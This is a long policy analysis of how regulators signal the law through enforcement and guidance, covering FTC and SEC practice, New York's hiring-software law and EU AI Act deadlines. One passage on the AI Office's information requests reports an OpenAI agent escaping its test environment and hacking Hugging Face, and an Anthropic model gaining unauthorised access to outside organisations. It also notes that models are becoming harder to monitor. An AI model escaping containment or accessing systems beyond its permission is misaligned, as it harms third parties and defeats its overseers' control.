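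Solove and Hartzog argue that the FTC's orders rarely contradict one another, in reply to critics who had accused the agency of suing at random and leaving companies to guess. They add that the many lawyers who study the orders have noted hardly any inconsistencies. This is good evidence that specialists can learn from settlements, but it comes from reading the orders and from emails with a handful of privacy lawyers, several of them former FTC officials. It doesn't show whether companies without such lawyers learned anything, or whether any company changed its practices. Solove and Hartzog also concede that a compromise that suits one company may not suit others, and that the FTC could bully small companies to reach larger ones.

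Two court cases tested how well FTC enforcement tells companies what the law requires. In 2015 an appeals court rejected the hotel group Wyndham's claim that it had lacked fair notice of its legal duties on data security. The judges thought the FTC's earlier complaints could have helped Wyndham see the risk, but they found the settlement orders of little use, since these admit no liability and mostly set out what a company must do in future. In 2018 another appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order's demand for "reasonable" security was too vague to enforce. A firm that wants to know what the law forbids will probably learn more from the complaint than from the order.

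Competition law seems to have been less suited to the method. PogoWasRight's *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act* reproduces the abstract of a 2014 article by Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, and his adviser Jan Rybnicek. They argued that a century of case-by-case development had failed to define "unfair methods of competition" and called for formal guidelines. Both pairs of writers may be right about their own field. The FTC brought many similar data-security cases within a few years, while cases resting only on unfair competition were rare, so competition lawyers had much less to compare.

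### Regulation by enforcement

Critics call it "regulation by enforcement" when an agency that could have written a rule makes new policy by suing companies instead. Brummer, Yadav and Zaring (2024) set out the benefits and drawbacks of this practice in *Regulation by Enforcement* and say they take no side.

In the United States, clarifying rules through enforcement cases is mostly legal. The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery* (1947) that it is mainly up to the agency whether to issue a general rule or proceed through individual cases. Lawson and Postell (2024) think lawyers have read too much into that decision. Brummer and colleagues add that the courts have not settled whether an agency may sue specifically to avoid the rulemaking procedure.

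They worry mainly that an agency learns less from a lawsuit than from writing a rule. An agency that writes a rule has to research the industry, weigh costs and benefits, and respond to comments from anyone affected. In a lawsuit it learns mostly about the defendant, and judges are free to ignore briefs from outsiders. The defendant may also be a poor representative of everyone else. In 2022 the SEC accused three people of insider trading and claimed that nine crypto-assets involved were securities. It sued neither the companies that had issued the assets nor the exchange that listed them, so three individuals had to argue a question that affected a whole industry.

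The SEC's claim that an asset is a security can affect the market before any court rules on it. An exchange may drop the asset as soon as the SEC makes the claim, and may also drop a similar asset that the SEC hasn't mentioned. The agency can therefore discourage a legal product even if it eventually loses the case, and small firms are the least able to contest its claims.

Enforcement does have advantages when a regulator is unsure. It can stop harm at once, and a mistaken interpretation in one case may do less damage than a mistaken rule for everyone. Phillips (2021), among others, wants agencies to make more policy through enforcement. In *Is "regulation by enforcement" a pretext for less enforcement?*, law professor Jeff Sovern replies that critics of the practice are actually objecting to laws that set standards instead of listing forbidden conduct. His reply is reasonable, since companies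 have to apply standards in many areas of law, but it doesn't explain why an agency that has already settled on an interpretation should wait until it brings a lawsuit to announce it.

Around 2000, the SEC wanted to stop companies from giving important news to favoured analysts before telling the public, but the law on the practice was unclear. The agency openly considered bringing test cases, then decided to write a rule with public comment instead.

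Brummer and colleagues advise agencies to bring cases soon after a disputed practice appears, and also to use enforcement only as a last resort, after explaining what they expect. Both recommendations are sensible, but they are hard to combine for AI because a practice may already be common by the time an agency has published guidance and given firms time to react.

### How the SEC changed its approach to crypto-assets

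Under US law, whether a crypto-asset is a security often depends on a test from *SEC v. Howey*, a 1946 case about Florida orange groves. An arrangement meets the test if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Bitcoin fits the test badly because no company backs it, while a token that a start-up sells to raise money may fit it well. Many crypto-assets fall somewhere between these two examples.

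In a July 2017 report, the SEC explained how it applied the test to tokens, and its staff published a longer framework in April 2019. After that it relied mainly on lawsuits and settlements. It had brought about 140 crypto-related actions by mid-2023, around 30% of them since late 2021, according to figures that Brummer and colleagues cite. The consultancy Cornerstone Research counted 33 new actions in 2024 and 13 in 2025.

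The change came with new leadership. On 21 January 2025 the SEC's acting chairman set up a crypto task force, and two days later the agency withdrew accounting guidance that had made it costly for firms to hold customers' crypto-assets (Mondaq, *SEC Crypto 2.0*). In a review from the law firm White & Case, Stewart (2026) describes regulators and legislators as having worked at "breakneck speed" since then.

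The table lists the main documents that address which assets and activities securities law covers, along with the 2025 no-action letters. It leaves out speeches, FAQs and statements about disclosure. The SEC's *Crypto Newsroom* lists many more documents.

| Date | Document | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2025 | Staff statement | Meme coins |
| 20 March 2025 | Staff statement | Mining |
| 4 April 2025 | Staff statement | Some stablecoins |
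| 29 May 2025 | Staff statement | Staking |
| 5 August 2025 | Staff statement | Liquid staking |
| 29 September 2025 | No-action letter | DoubleZero's token |
| 30 September 2025 | No-action letter | Custody by state trust companies |
| 24 November 2025 | No-action letter | Fuse's energy token |
| 11 December 2025 | No-action letter | Tokenised securities at a clearing house |
| 23 March 2026 | Commission interpretation takes effect | Crypto-assets generally |

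The staff issued the five statements within 159 days, about one every 40 days. The interpretation, published with guidance from the commodities regulator (SEC and CFTC, 2026), took effect 426 days after the task force began work. It carries more weight than the staff statements because the commissioners themselves adopted it. It replaced the 2019 staff framework after almost seven years but left the *Howey* test in place. Only the courts or Congress can change that test, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *SEC Clarifies Status of Crypto Assets Under Federal Securities Laws*.

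The staff have since applied the general interpretation to particular assets. In a no-action letter listed in a table kept by the SEC (2025), they agreed that Canton Coin was a "digital commodity" as the interpretation uses the term. They relied on the applicant's statement that no central party runs its network. Another issuer can learn more from this letter than from a settlement, because the staff explain which facts led them to their view.

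The SEC also dropped some of its biggest cases. It ended its lawsuit against the exchange Coinbase on the day of the meme coin statement, and its lawsuit against Binance on the day of the staking statement. Firms that had treated those complaints as the best available guide to the law had to work out again what it required. A future SEC could withdraw the new staff statements just as easily.

In a 2025 study in *Finance Research Letters*, Saggu and co-authors found that crypto-assets lost about 5% of their value in the three days after the SEC called them securities, and about 17% within 30 days. This shows that the lawsuits mattered to investors, but not that uncertainty caused the fall. Investors may have expected exchanges to drop the assets, or may have accepted the SEC's view that they were securities.

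Nobody seems to have measured how the new guidance affected firms or markets. A simple before-and-after comparison would be nearly useless, because a new president, new stablecoin legislation and the end of major lawsuits all came at about the same time. Researchers could design a better test using the dates in the table. For example, liquid staking services waited 68 days longer for a statement than ordinary staking services, so researchers could check whether investment in the two diverged during that period. However, the gap is short, and investors may have anticipated the later statement.

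### Deceptive AI claims and the Rytr order

The FTC's AI cases show that some lessons from enforcement last longer than others. On 25 September 2024 the agency announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The FTC said the company had never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Three others involved businesses that had promised customers easy income from online stores, supposedly with the help of AI.

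Other companies could fairly safely conclude from these four cases that the FTC was applying to AI the long-standing requirement that advertisers have evidence for their claims. By early December it had brought two similar cases, over claims that a scanner could reliably detect weapons and that facial recognition software was free of bias. A vendor that advertised its CV-sorting tool as unbiased therefore had reason to check that it had evidence for that claim.

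The fifth case was different. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could produce customer reviews. A user could enter a few words and get a detailed review containing claims the user had never made. The FTC said some subscribers had generated hundreds of reviews and a few had generated tens of thousands. It charged Rytr with giving others the means to deceive. The final order, approved in December 2024, banned the company from selling any service for writing reviews.

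Other AI companies could read this order as applying only to tools that a company promotes for writing reviews, or to any tool that invents factual details, which would cover most chatbots. Depending on how cautious it was, a developer might have removed a useful function or decided that a general-purpose assistant was safe.

The order lasted about a year. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC orders that unduly burden AI innovation, and on 22 December the FTC set the Rytr order aside. It said the complaint had not met the legal requirements for a violation and that the order unduly burdened innovation. Companies that had removed similar functions because of the order had relied on an interpretation the agency no longer held.

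They did have some warning. The FTC had voted three to two to bring the case, and the dissenters had objected that the agency was punishing a tool that also had legitimate uses. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman in January 2025. A close vote on a new legal theory is a good reason to expect a reversal if leadership changes. Companies could also read too much into the reversal, because fake reviews are still illegal under an FTC rule that took effect in October 2024.

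### New York's hiring law: guidance with little enforcement

New York City published rules and an FAQ for its law on hiring software but put hardly any pressure on employers. Local Law 144 covers tools that score or rank candidates for jobs in the city. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio.

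The duties formally applied from 1 January 2023, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection delayed enforcement while it worked on the rules. It published the final rules on 6 April and began enforcement on 5 July. The lead time was therefore −95 days measured to the date in the law, or 90 days measured to the start of enforcement, the date that mattered to employers. The FAQ came out only about a week before enforcement began.

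The rules narrowed the law considerably. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that gives the software's score and the recruiter's opinion equal weight can decide that the law doesn't apply, and nobody outside the company can easily check this.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and co-authors had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires, much as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had visibly published an audit.

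The researchers could not calculate a compliance rate from this figure because they could not tell which of the 391 employers used a tool covered by the law. If 40 did, 18 audits would mean that 45% complied. If 200 did, the rate would be 9%. A missing audit may mean that an employer is breaking the law or that it is exempt, a problem the researchers call "null compliance."

The New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 covered the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years, perhaps partly because candidates rarely know when software has rejected them. Complaining was also difficult, since 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about such software did not reach the right place.

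The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They couldn't be certain, because they had the same trouble working out who was covered. But that alone doesn't explain so large a gap, and the department probably hadn't looked very hard.

With so little enforcement, ignoring the law was cheap. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an audit costs $20,000. If the city catches an employer ignoring the law, the employer spends $20,000 on its defence and has a 50% chance of paying $150,000 in fines. Under Parrillo's breakdown of the risk, the expected cost of ignoring the law is $95,000 times the chance of being caught. Ignoring the law therefore saves money unless that chance is above 21%, and two complaints in two years suggest it was far lower. Complying could also invite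 a discrimination lawsuit if the published audit had bad results.

The New York evidence doesn't prove that guidance is useless without enforcement. Nobody has compared the city with a similar one that enforced the same rules strictly, and the narrow definition might have kept the number of audits low even under strict enforcement. The guidance may even have lowered the number by showing employers how to stay outside the law.

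### The AI Office's first requests for information

A regulator can signal how it interprets a rule by asking questions, long before it accuses anyone of breaking it. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, a year after providers' duties began to apply. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

The AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information", but Mätzler observes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the contents were not so simple. Mätzler, who represents model providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. The AI Office now expected providers to have their documents ready, and it asked extra questions of those whose models could pose systemic risks.

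Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that the EU's information requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, described some of their contents in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers of the most advanced models stop people or AI systems from stealing the models, including how they protect buildings and hardware. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, how they handle outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor how models are used after release.

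More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. According to Virkkunen, the Commission contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Other developers could conclude from this that they should publish the summary and answer informal questions.

The safety questions are much harder to learn from. They show which subjects the AI Office considers important, and a developer with no plan for outside evaluation now knows it needs one. But companies can't tell from a question about evaluators' access how much access is enough. They also couldn't infer much from who was asked. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them, so a company that received no request might have satisfied the AI Office or might just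 have talked to it recently.

Euractiv explains that companies are legally required to answer the European Commission's requests for information. If a company doesn't, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine. It can also evaluate models itself, order specific measures and, as a last resort, fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover for breaking the rules. The Commission's *Article 91* page gives the legal basis for the requests, which must each state a purpose and set a deadline. A misleading answer can also lead to a fine.

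By October it was public that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, links the requests to two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Other developers could conclude that voluntary disclosure doesn't protect a company from formal questions, but they couldn't tell what the documents had lacked.

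The Commission later asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That question matters to every leading developer because a safety plan that depends on monitoring may need another safeguard.

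It isn't clear that the AI Act covers these incidents. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape during testing, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree. The Commission's request suggests that it thinks the Act may apply, but doesn't settle the matter. A company could refuse to answer and eventually take the dispute to court, but it probably won't risk its relationship with the AI Office, so the legal question may stay open.

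The Commission did not name the recipients in August, and neither the full questions nor the answers appear to be public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the AI Office accepted an answer, or whether the answer was true. An open letter that Uuk summarises urges the EU to build the capacity to check what providers report about themselves. That would take more people, as the evaluation unit had a staff of 36 when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

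The AI Office could make its questions more useful by publishing the standard ones, without recipients' names or incident details. Developers that received no request could then check their own practices against the list. Publishing the questions would reveal little about any company, because most trade secrets are in the answers.

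## The EU AI Act's guidelines and when they arrived

Most companies covered by the AI Act depend on the European Commission's guidelines, because they will never get a letter from the AI Office. The Commission published most of these guidelines within about two weeks before or after the duties began. The guidelines on high-risk systems ran much later, as did the technical standards meant to accompany them, so the EU postponed the duties for those systems.

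### From first draft to translation

The AI Office drafts the guidelines, usually after asking companies, researchers and NGOs what they find unclear. It began this consultation for the high-risk guidelines in June 2025. Member states also comment through the AI Board, a committee of their representatives. The Commission then publishes the draft for more feedback. It consults the Board again before adopting the final text, according to its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026).

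The time between draft and final guidelines varies a lot. The Commission published its draft transparency guidelines in May 2026 and the final version on 20 July. It published the draft high-risk guidelines on 19 May and later extended the comment deadline from 23 June to 23 July, as Secure Privacy reports. No final text seems to have appeared by 5 December, 200 days after the draft. The AI Board met in November, but Uuk's summary of the meeting doesn't mention the guidelines, and the next meeting is expected in early March. Unless the Board has already given its views, the Commission would have to consult it before that meeting to finish by the end of the year, as promised.

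The transparency duties still began on 2 August 2026, while the high-risk duties moved to a later date. The high-risk guidelines have taken longer, which fits the earlier argument that a regulator with more time will use some of it. But they also cover far more products, so they might have been slower anyway.

On 20 July the European Commission approved only the content of the transparency guidelines, because the transparency duties were about to begin and the guidelines hadn't yet been translated into all 24 official EU languages. It said it would formally adopt them once every language version was available, and that they would be applicable only from then. It's unclear what "applicable" means for guidelines that aren't binding. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) nonetheless treated the July text as final and told readers that national authorities would use it as their primary reference.

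The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) are available in every official EU language except Romanian, 23 in all, on a web page last updated on 5 November. A Slovak online shop owner who doesn't read legal English therefore probably had no guidance they could read until after the transparency obligations had begun.

### Lead times so far

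The table counts from the day the Commission published each text in English, not from formal adoption.

| Guidance | Published | Duty applies from | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 4 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 | −2 days |
| Definition of an AI system | 6 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 | −4 days |
| General-purpose AI models | 18 July 2025 | 2 August 2025 | 15 days |
| Transparency | 20 July 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 13 days |
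| High-risk classification, as originally planned | 2 February 2026 (deadline) | 2 August 2026 | 181 days |
| High-risk classification, draft | 19 May 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 562 days |
| Impact assessment template, draft | 16 November 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 381 days |

The high-risk rows show the date for Annex III systems, such as recruitment tools. The deadline for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028.

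The 2025 guidelines look worse in the table than they were in practice. Firms could not be fined for prohibited practices until 2 August 2025, 179 days after the guidelines on those practices came out. Developers of general-purpose models had 380 days with their guidelines before the AI Office could enforce the rules.

The transparency guidelines left firms the least time to prepare, because enforcement began on the same day as the duties. These duties require chatbots to tell people they are talking to an AI, and image and text generators to mark their output so that software can detect it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) describes the July guidelines as the Commission's first comprehensive interpretation of these duties, so until then firms had only the May draft to work from.

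Two things softened the deadline. Generators already on the market did not have to mark their output until 2 December 2026, 135 days after the guidelines arrived. Article 99 of the Act also requires member states to take guidelines issued under Article 96 into account in their rules on penalties. A firm that followed the transparency guidelines can therefore argue for a lower fine if the guidelines' interpretation turns out to be wrong, though a reduction is not guaranteed.

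### An early draft: the impact assessment template

The template for fundamental rights impact assessments has the longest lead time of any text written after the postponement. Public bodies, banks that score borrowers and some other deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work) must assess how certain high-risk systems could affect people's rights before using those systems. The AI Office drew up a questionnaire for these assessments with the EU's fundamental rights agency.

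The draft template was published on 16 November 2026, which gives it a lead time of 381 days before 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* gives 15 January 2027, 60 days after publication, as the last day for comments. The final version will therefore have a lead time of at most 321 days, and less if the AI Office makes substantial changes.

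Without the postponement, the draft would have appeared 106 days after the duty began. Before the draft appeared, *Proposing PaFRIA* had set out its own assessment process because the AI Office had not yet produced the template the Act required. Organisations that adopted such a process early may have to redo part of the work, because deployers will have to use the official template once it is final. This requirement gives the template more force than ordinary guidance and makes mistakes in it more serious.

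The AI Office also invited deployers to try the draft form on one of their own systems, with applications due by 4 December 2026. A trial can show how long the form takes to fill in and which questions a hospital or a bank can't answer, whereas comments mostly show what people think of the form when they read it.

Other guidance will leave companies much less time to prepare. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a plan for monitoring their products after sale. The Commission originally had to adopt a template for the plan by 2 February 2026, 181 days before the duty was due to apply. The amended Act delays the duty by 16 months and gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template, which halves the planned lead time to 91 days.

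### The standards that didn't come

A vendor can learn from guidelines whether its system is high-risk. The EU relies mainly on harmonised standards to explain what the vendor then has to do. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and a standard can specify how to measure accuracy and what to record.

In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver these standards by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's research note, they missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission extended it to August 2025, and they missed that too. The first standard, which covers quality management (how a provider organises its own checks and procedures), came out in October 2026, about 18 months after the original deadline. The others were still in development.

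The Commission made its request more than a year before the Act was published. This let the committees start early, but they may have lost some of the time they gained because legislators were still rewriting the law.

Missing standards also prevent manufacturers from using a cheaper way to comply. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer skip an outside assessment if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it has also followed standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the requirements for high-risk systems, so one standard on quality management isn't enough. Until the remaining standards are available, more manufacturers will need an assessment by a notified body, and these bodies quickly became a bottleneck under the medical device rules.

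### How the EU moved the dates

In July 2025, after dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause, a Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause. About four and a half months later, on 19 November, the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026)).

Under the proposal, the Commission would first have confirmed that enough standards and guidance were available. The duties would have begun six months after that for Annex III systems, and 12 months after it for AI in regulated products. If no confirmation came, they would have begun on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. For Annex III systems, then, the start would have been whichever came first:

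confirmation date + 6 months, or 2 December 2027.

The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, dropped the confirmation and fixed the start dates at the latest ones the proposal allowed. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 February 2027 that everything was ready, a CV vendor's duties would have begun on 1 August 2027 under the proposal, four months earlier than they now will. A confirmation after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference. Only one standard existed by October 2026, so an early confirmation was unlikely, and the fixed dates probably reduced public protection little, if at all, compared with the proposal.

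They gave firms a date to plan for. Under the proposal, a vendor might have had only six months' notice. The proposal would also have rewarded slow work on the standards, and many of the experts who write them come from companies that will have to comply. Nobody seems to have shown that companies delayed the work on purpose, but it was sensible not to give them a reason to do so.

The fixed dates only partly solve this problem, because the EU has now shown that it will move a fixed date when the standards are late. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council tell the Commission to have the supporting measures in place "in due time", to avoid further delays. That puts some political pressure on the Commission, but the regulation doesn't specify what happens if the measures are late again.

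In the same preamble, the legislators attribute the postponement to late standards and guidance, and to member states' delays in setting up their national authorities. They also say that keeping the original date risked increasing costs significantly. They don't indicate how much each reason mattered.

Late guidance alone probably didn't lead the EU to postpone duties. The EU let the transparency duties begin on time, 13 days after the guidelines came out, and gave a few more months only to generative AI systems already on the market. It postponed the duties that depended on missing standards.

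### When was the amendment adopted?

The Official Journal, the EU's official record, dates the Parliament's vote on the regulation to 16 June 2026 and the Council's decision to 29 June. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) also reported the Council's approval on 29 June. The Parliament's research note says both institutions adopted the regulation on 29 May, but that date is probably one month too early.

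The two presidents signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal and six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

Firms had some earlier warning, because negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May (itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* (2026)), 87 days before the old date. A vendor that stopped preparing then took a small risk that the formal votes would fail or come too late. A more cautious vendor kept preparing and spent money in June and July that it could have spent a year later.

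### What the draft guidelines changed for one product

The CV-filing module, which leaves the ranking to recruiters, shows how clarification helps a vendor. Before 19 May 2026, the vendor had only the Act to go on. Its list of high-risk uses suggested that the module was high-risk, but its exemptions suggested otherwise. A careful lawyer could have defended either answer, and a nervous vendor would have complied with the high-risk rules in case they applied.

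*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that compliance costs €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. If that range applies here, the nervous vendor would have spent that much on a product the draft guidelines now treat as exempt. The vendor still has to write down its reasoning and register the module, which should cost far less.

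A vendor of ranking software gets no such saving, because the draft confirms that its product is high-risk. The vendor may even be worse off than before if it had hoped to argue otherwise. Clear guidance benefits job applicants here by making that argument harder.

Borderline cases like this seem to have been common. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies under the draft law. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, but could not classify the other 40%. Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise with the 2026 guidelines. Doing so would be one of the cheapest ways to measure their effect, because it would show whether the unclear share had fallen.

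Even then, the vendor would know only whether the Act's main duties apply to it. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft covers only classification, and that guidance on the duties is still to come.

Legislators clarified another doubtful category in the amendment itself. AI in a regulated product can be high-risk if it is a "safety component", and the old definition left many manufacturers unsure what counted. For example, software in a lift might predict which floor people will want, so that they wait less. A cautious manufacturer might have worried that this was a safety component because lifts can injure people. Under the amended Act, AI used only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. Unlike a guideline, this rule binds authorities and courts, but manufacturers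 must still work out whether a failure could be dangerous.

To save work, the amendment also removed the requirement that providers claiming an exemption enter a short summary of their reasons in the EU database. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but other vendors could have used the summaries to see how providers had justified exempting similar software.

### What firms say and what anyone has measured

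The evidence on how late guidance has affected firms is poor. Most of it consists of estimates made in advance, statements of intention and companies' own explanations.

The figure Mills reports is an estimate of what compliance should cost, and it doesn't separate the cost of meeting the duties from the cost of not understanding them. For a firm with ten high-risk systems, it comes to roughly €240,000 to €400,000, but that is probably too high if the systems can share documents and procedures.

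A small firm may have the opposite problem, because some costs don't depend on how many systems it has. A 2021 study for the Commission, led by Andrea Renda, estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch costs €193,000 to €330,000, a large sum for a start-up with one product. The amended Act lets small and medium-sized firms meet some of the quality management requirements in a simplified way, which only the very smallest firms could do before. The Commission still has to write the guidelines that explain which requirements this covers.

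Surveys mostly record what firms expect. Several national AI associations surveyed 113 European AI start-ups in 2022, and 16% said they were considering giving up AI development or moving out of the EU. The start-ups were reacting to an unfinished law, and saying they might leave committed them to nothing. The survey didn't measure how many left, and it came far too early to measure the effects of guidance. No public body seems to have surveyed the same firms about their preparations before and after a guideline came out.

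Product launches are easier to observe, since anyone can check whether a product is on sale. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its new AI features from the EU, and it released them on iPhones there the following spring. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models for text and images in the EU. These were more than complaints, because Europeans had to wait for the products or go without them.

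But neither case is good evidence about the AI Act. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its main dispute with European regulators at the time was about using personal data for training. None of the AI Act's obligations applied yet. Companies also have an interest in blaming regulation for a delay, and outsiders can't tell whether the product would otherwise have been ready.

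Researchers could use the high-risk draft for a better test. Its release on 19 May 2026 was good news for vendors of filing software and bad news for vendors of ranking software. If late guidance had been holding back harmless products, launches of filing software should have picked up after that date compared with launches of similar office software that was never in danger of being classified as high-risk. However, negotiators had agreed on the postponement only 12 days earlier, and it could also have affected launches of filing software. Comparing them with launches of ranking software would help, since the postponement applied to both.

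### Needed time or a reward for delay?

Supporters of the postponement argue that firms can't comply with rules that haven't been fully explained. Without standards, two honest vendors might test for bias in different ways, and each might learn years later that its authority preferred a different method. Some products would also have needed certificates from bodies that were not yet ready to issue them. The EU's experience with medical devices lends this argument some support.

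In November 2025, 127 civil society organisations condemned the wider package, which includes the postponement, as a rollback of digital rights. In a January 2026 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities were also concerned about delaying the core high-risk rules while AI was developing so quickly. Under the postponement, software can rank job applicants for another 16 months without having to meet the Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight. Discrimination and data protection laws still apply, but rejected applicants rarely know enough to use them.

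The lead times partly support both sides. The original plan gave firms 181 days between the classification guidelines and the duties. If the Commission adopts the final text on 31 December 2026, they will have 336 days. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy, 2026) suggested that the postponement might offset the missed deadline. For these guidelines, it more than offsets the delay, as a postponement of about 11 months would have restored the original lead time.

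Even a 16-month postponement looks too short for the standards. The original plan left about 15 months between the standards' deadline and the date the duties applied. Keeping that gap before December 2027 required standards by about September 2026, and none had been published by then. The late standards are therefore the main justification for the postponement, and late guidelines alone would have justified a shorter one.

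Suppose a vendor spent €40,000 on compliance in time for August 2026, while a competitor that had done nothing put off the same work for 16 months. At 10% interest, the competitor gained about €4,800, a minor disadvantage for the first vendor. The competitor gains more by waiting for the guidelines and standards. If a third of the early vendor's work turns out to be unnecessary or wrong, the competitor saves another €13,000 or so, before interest.

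Vendors may benefit most from the rule on older products, under which the high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market on 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to the preamble, selling a single unit before the deadline covers later units of the same model, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The postponement therefore gave private vendors 16 more months to launch a ranking tool that they could keep selling without meeting the new requirements.

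This matters less for software that changes constantly, because a significant update triggers all the duties. But that rule gives vendors a reason to delay significant updates, including ones that would make a tool fairer. Guidance will also have to define a significant change, and vendors would need that definition well before December 2027 to decide what to launch.

The postponement may also affect how firms treat the next deadline. Those that believed the Commission in July 2025 and prepared on time paid more than those that didn't. Vendors that remember this may put off preparing in 2027, expecting the EU to move the date again. If enough of them do, few will be ready, and the EU will have a new reason to postpone.

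## The code of practice for general-purpose AI models

The duties of companies that develop general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, as planned, even though the EU had no harmonised standards for these models either. Developers instead had a code of practice, which outside experts had finished 23 days earlier.

### Why the Act left the details to a code

The AI Act describes these duties in very general terms. The heaviest apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must assess and mitigate the risks, but the Act doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable.

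Legislators wrote most of these rules late in the negotiations, after ChatGPT had drawn attention to such models. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments objected to imposing untested rules on developers and proposed codes of conduct instead. The compromise became Article 56, under which the AI Office encourages the drafting of codes and invites developers to take part. Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the codes to be ready. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August, the Commission could write common rules itself, which gave developers a reason to cooperate.

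The code was meant to be temporary, until standards arrived. But according to the European Parliament's research note, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026. The first standard for high-risk systems took about 41 months from request to publication. At that pace, a request made now would produce its first standard in 2030.

### How the experts wrote it

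The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. They ran four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. An opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and nearly 1,400 people took part in the first round of drafting, according to *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025).

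The drafting was rushed from the start. The second draft came only 35 days after the first, and participants then had 27 days, including Christmas, to comment. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the experts warned that a passage might be unchanged only because they had not got to it yet. Participants still sent 354 responses on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

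The experts missed the May deadline and published the final text on 10 July 2025. This left developers 23 days before the duties took effect, instead of the planned 92. The AI Office and the AI Board did not confirm that the code was adequate until 1 August, so developers had one day's notice that they could officially use it to show compliance. The AI Office could not enforce the duties until 388 days after the final text was published, which reduced the harm from the delay.

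### One requirement in four versions

The consultation changed, for example, the rule on whether a developer must let outsiders test a model with systemic risk before releasing it.

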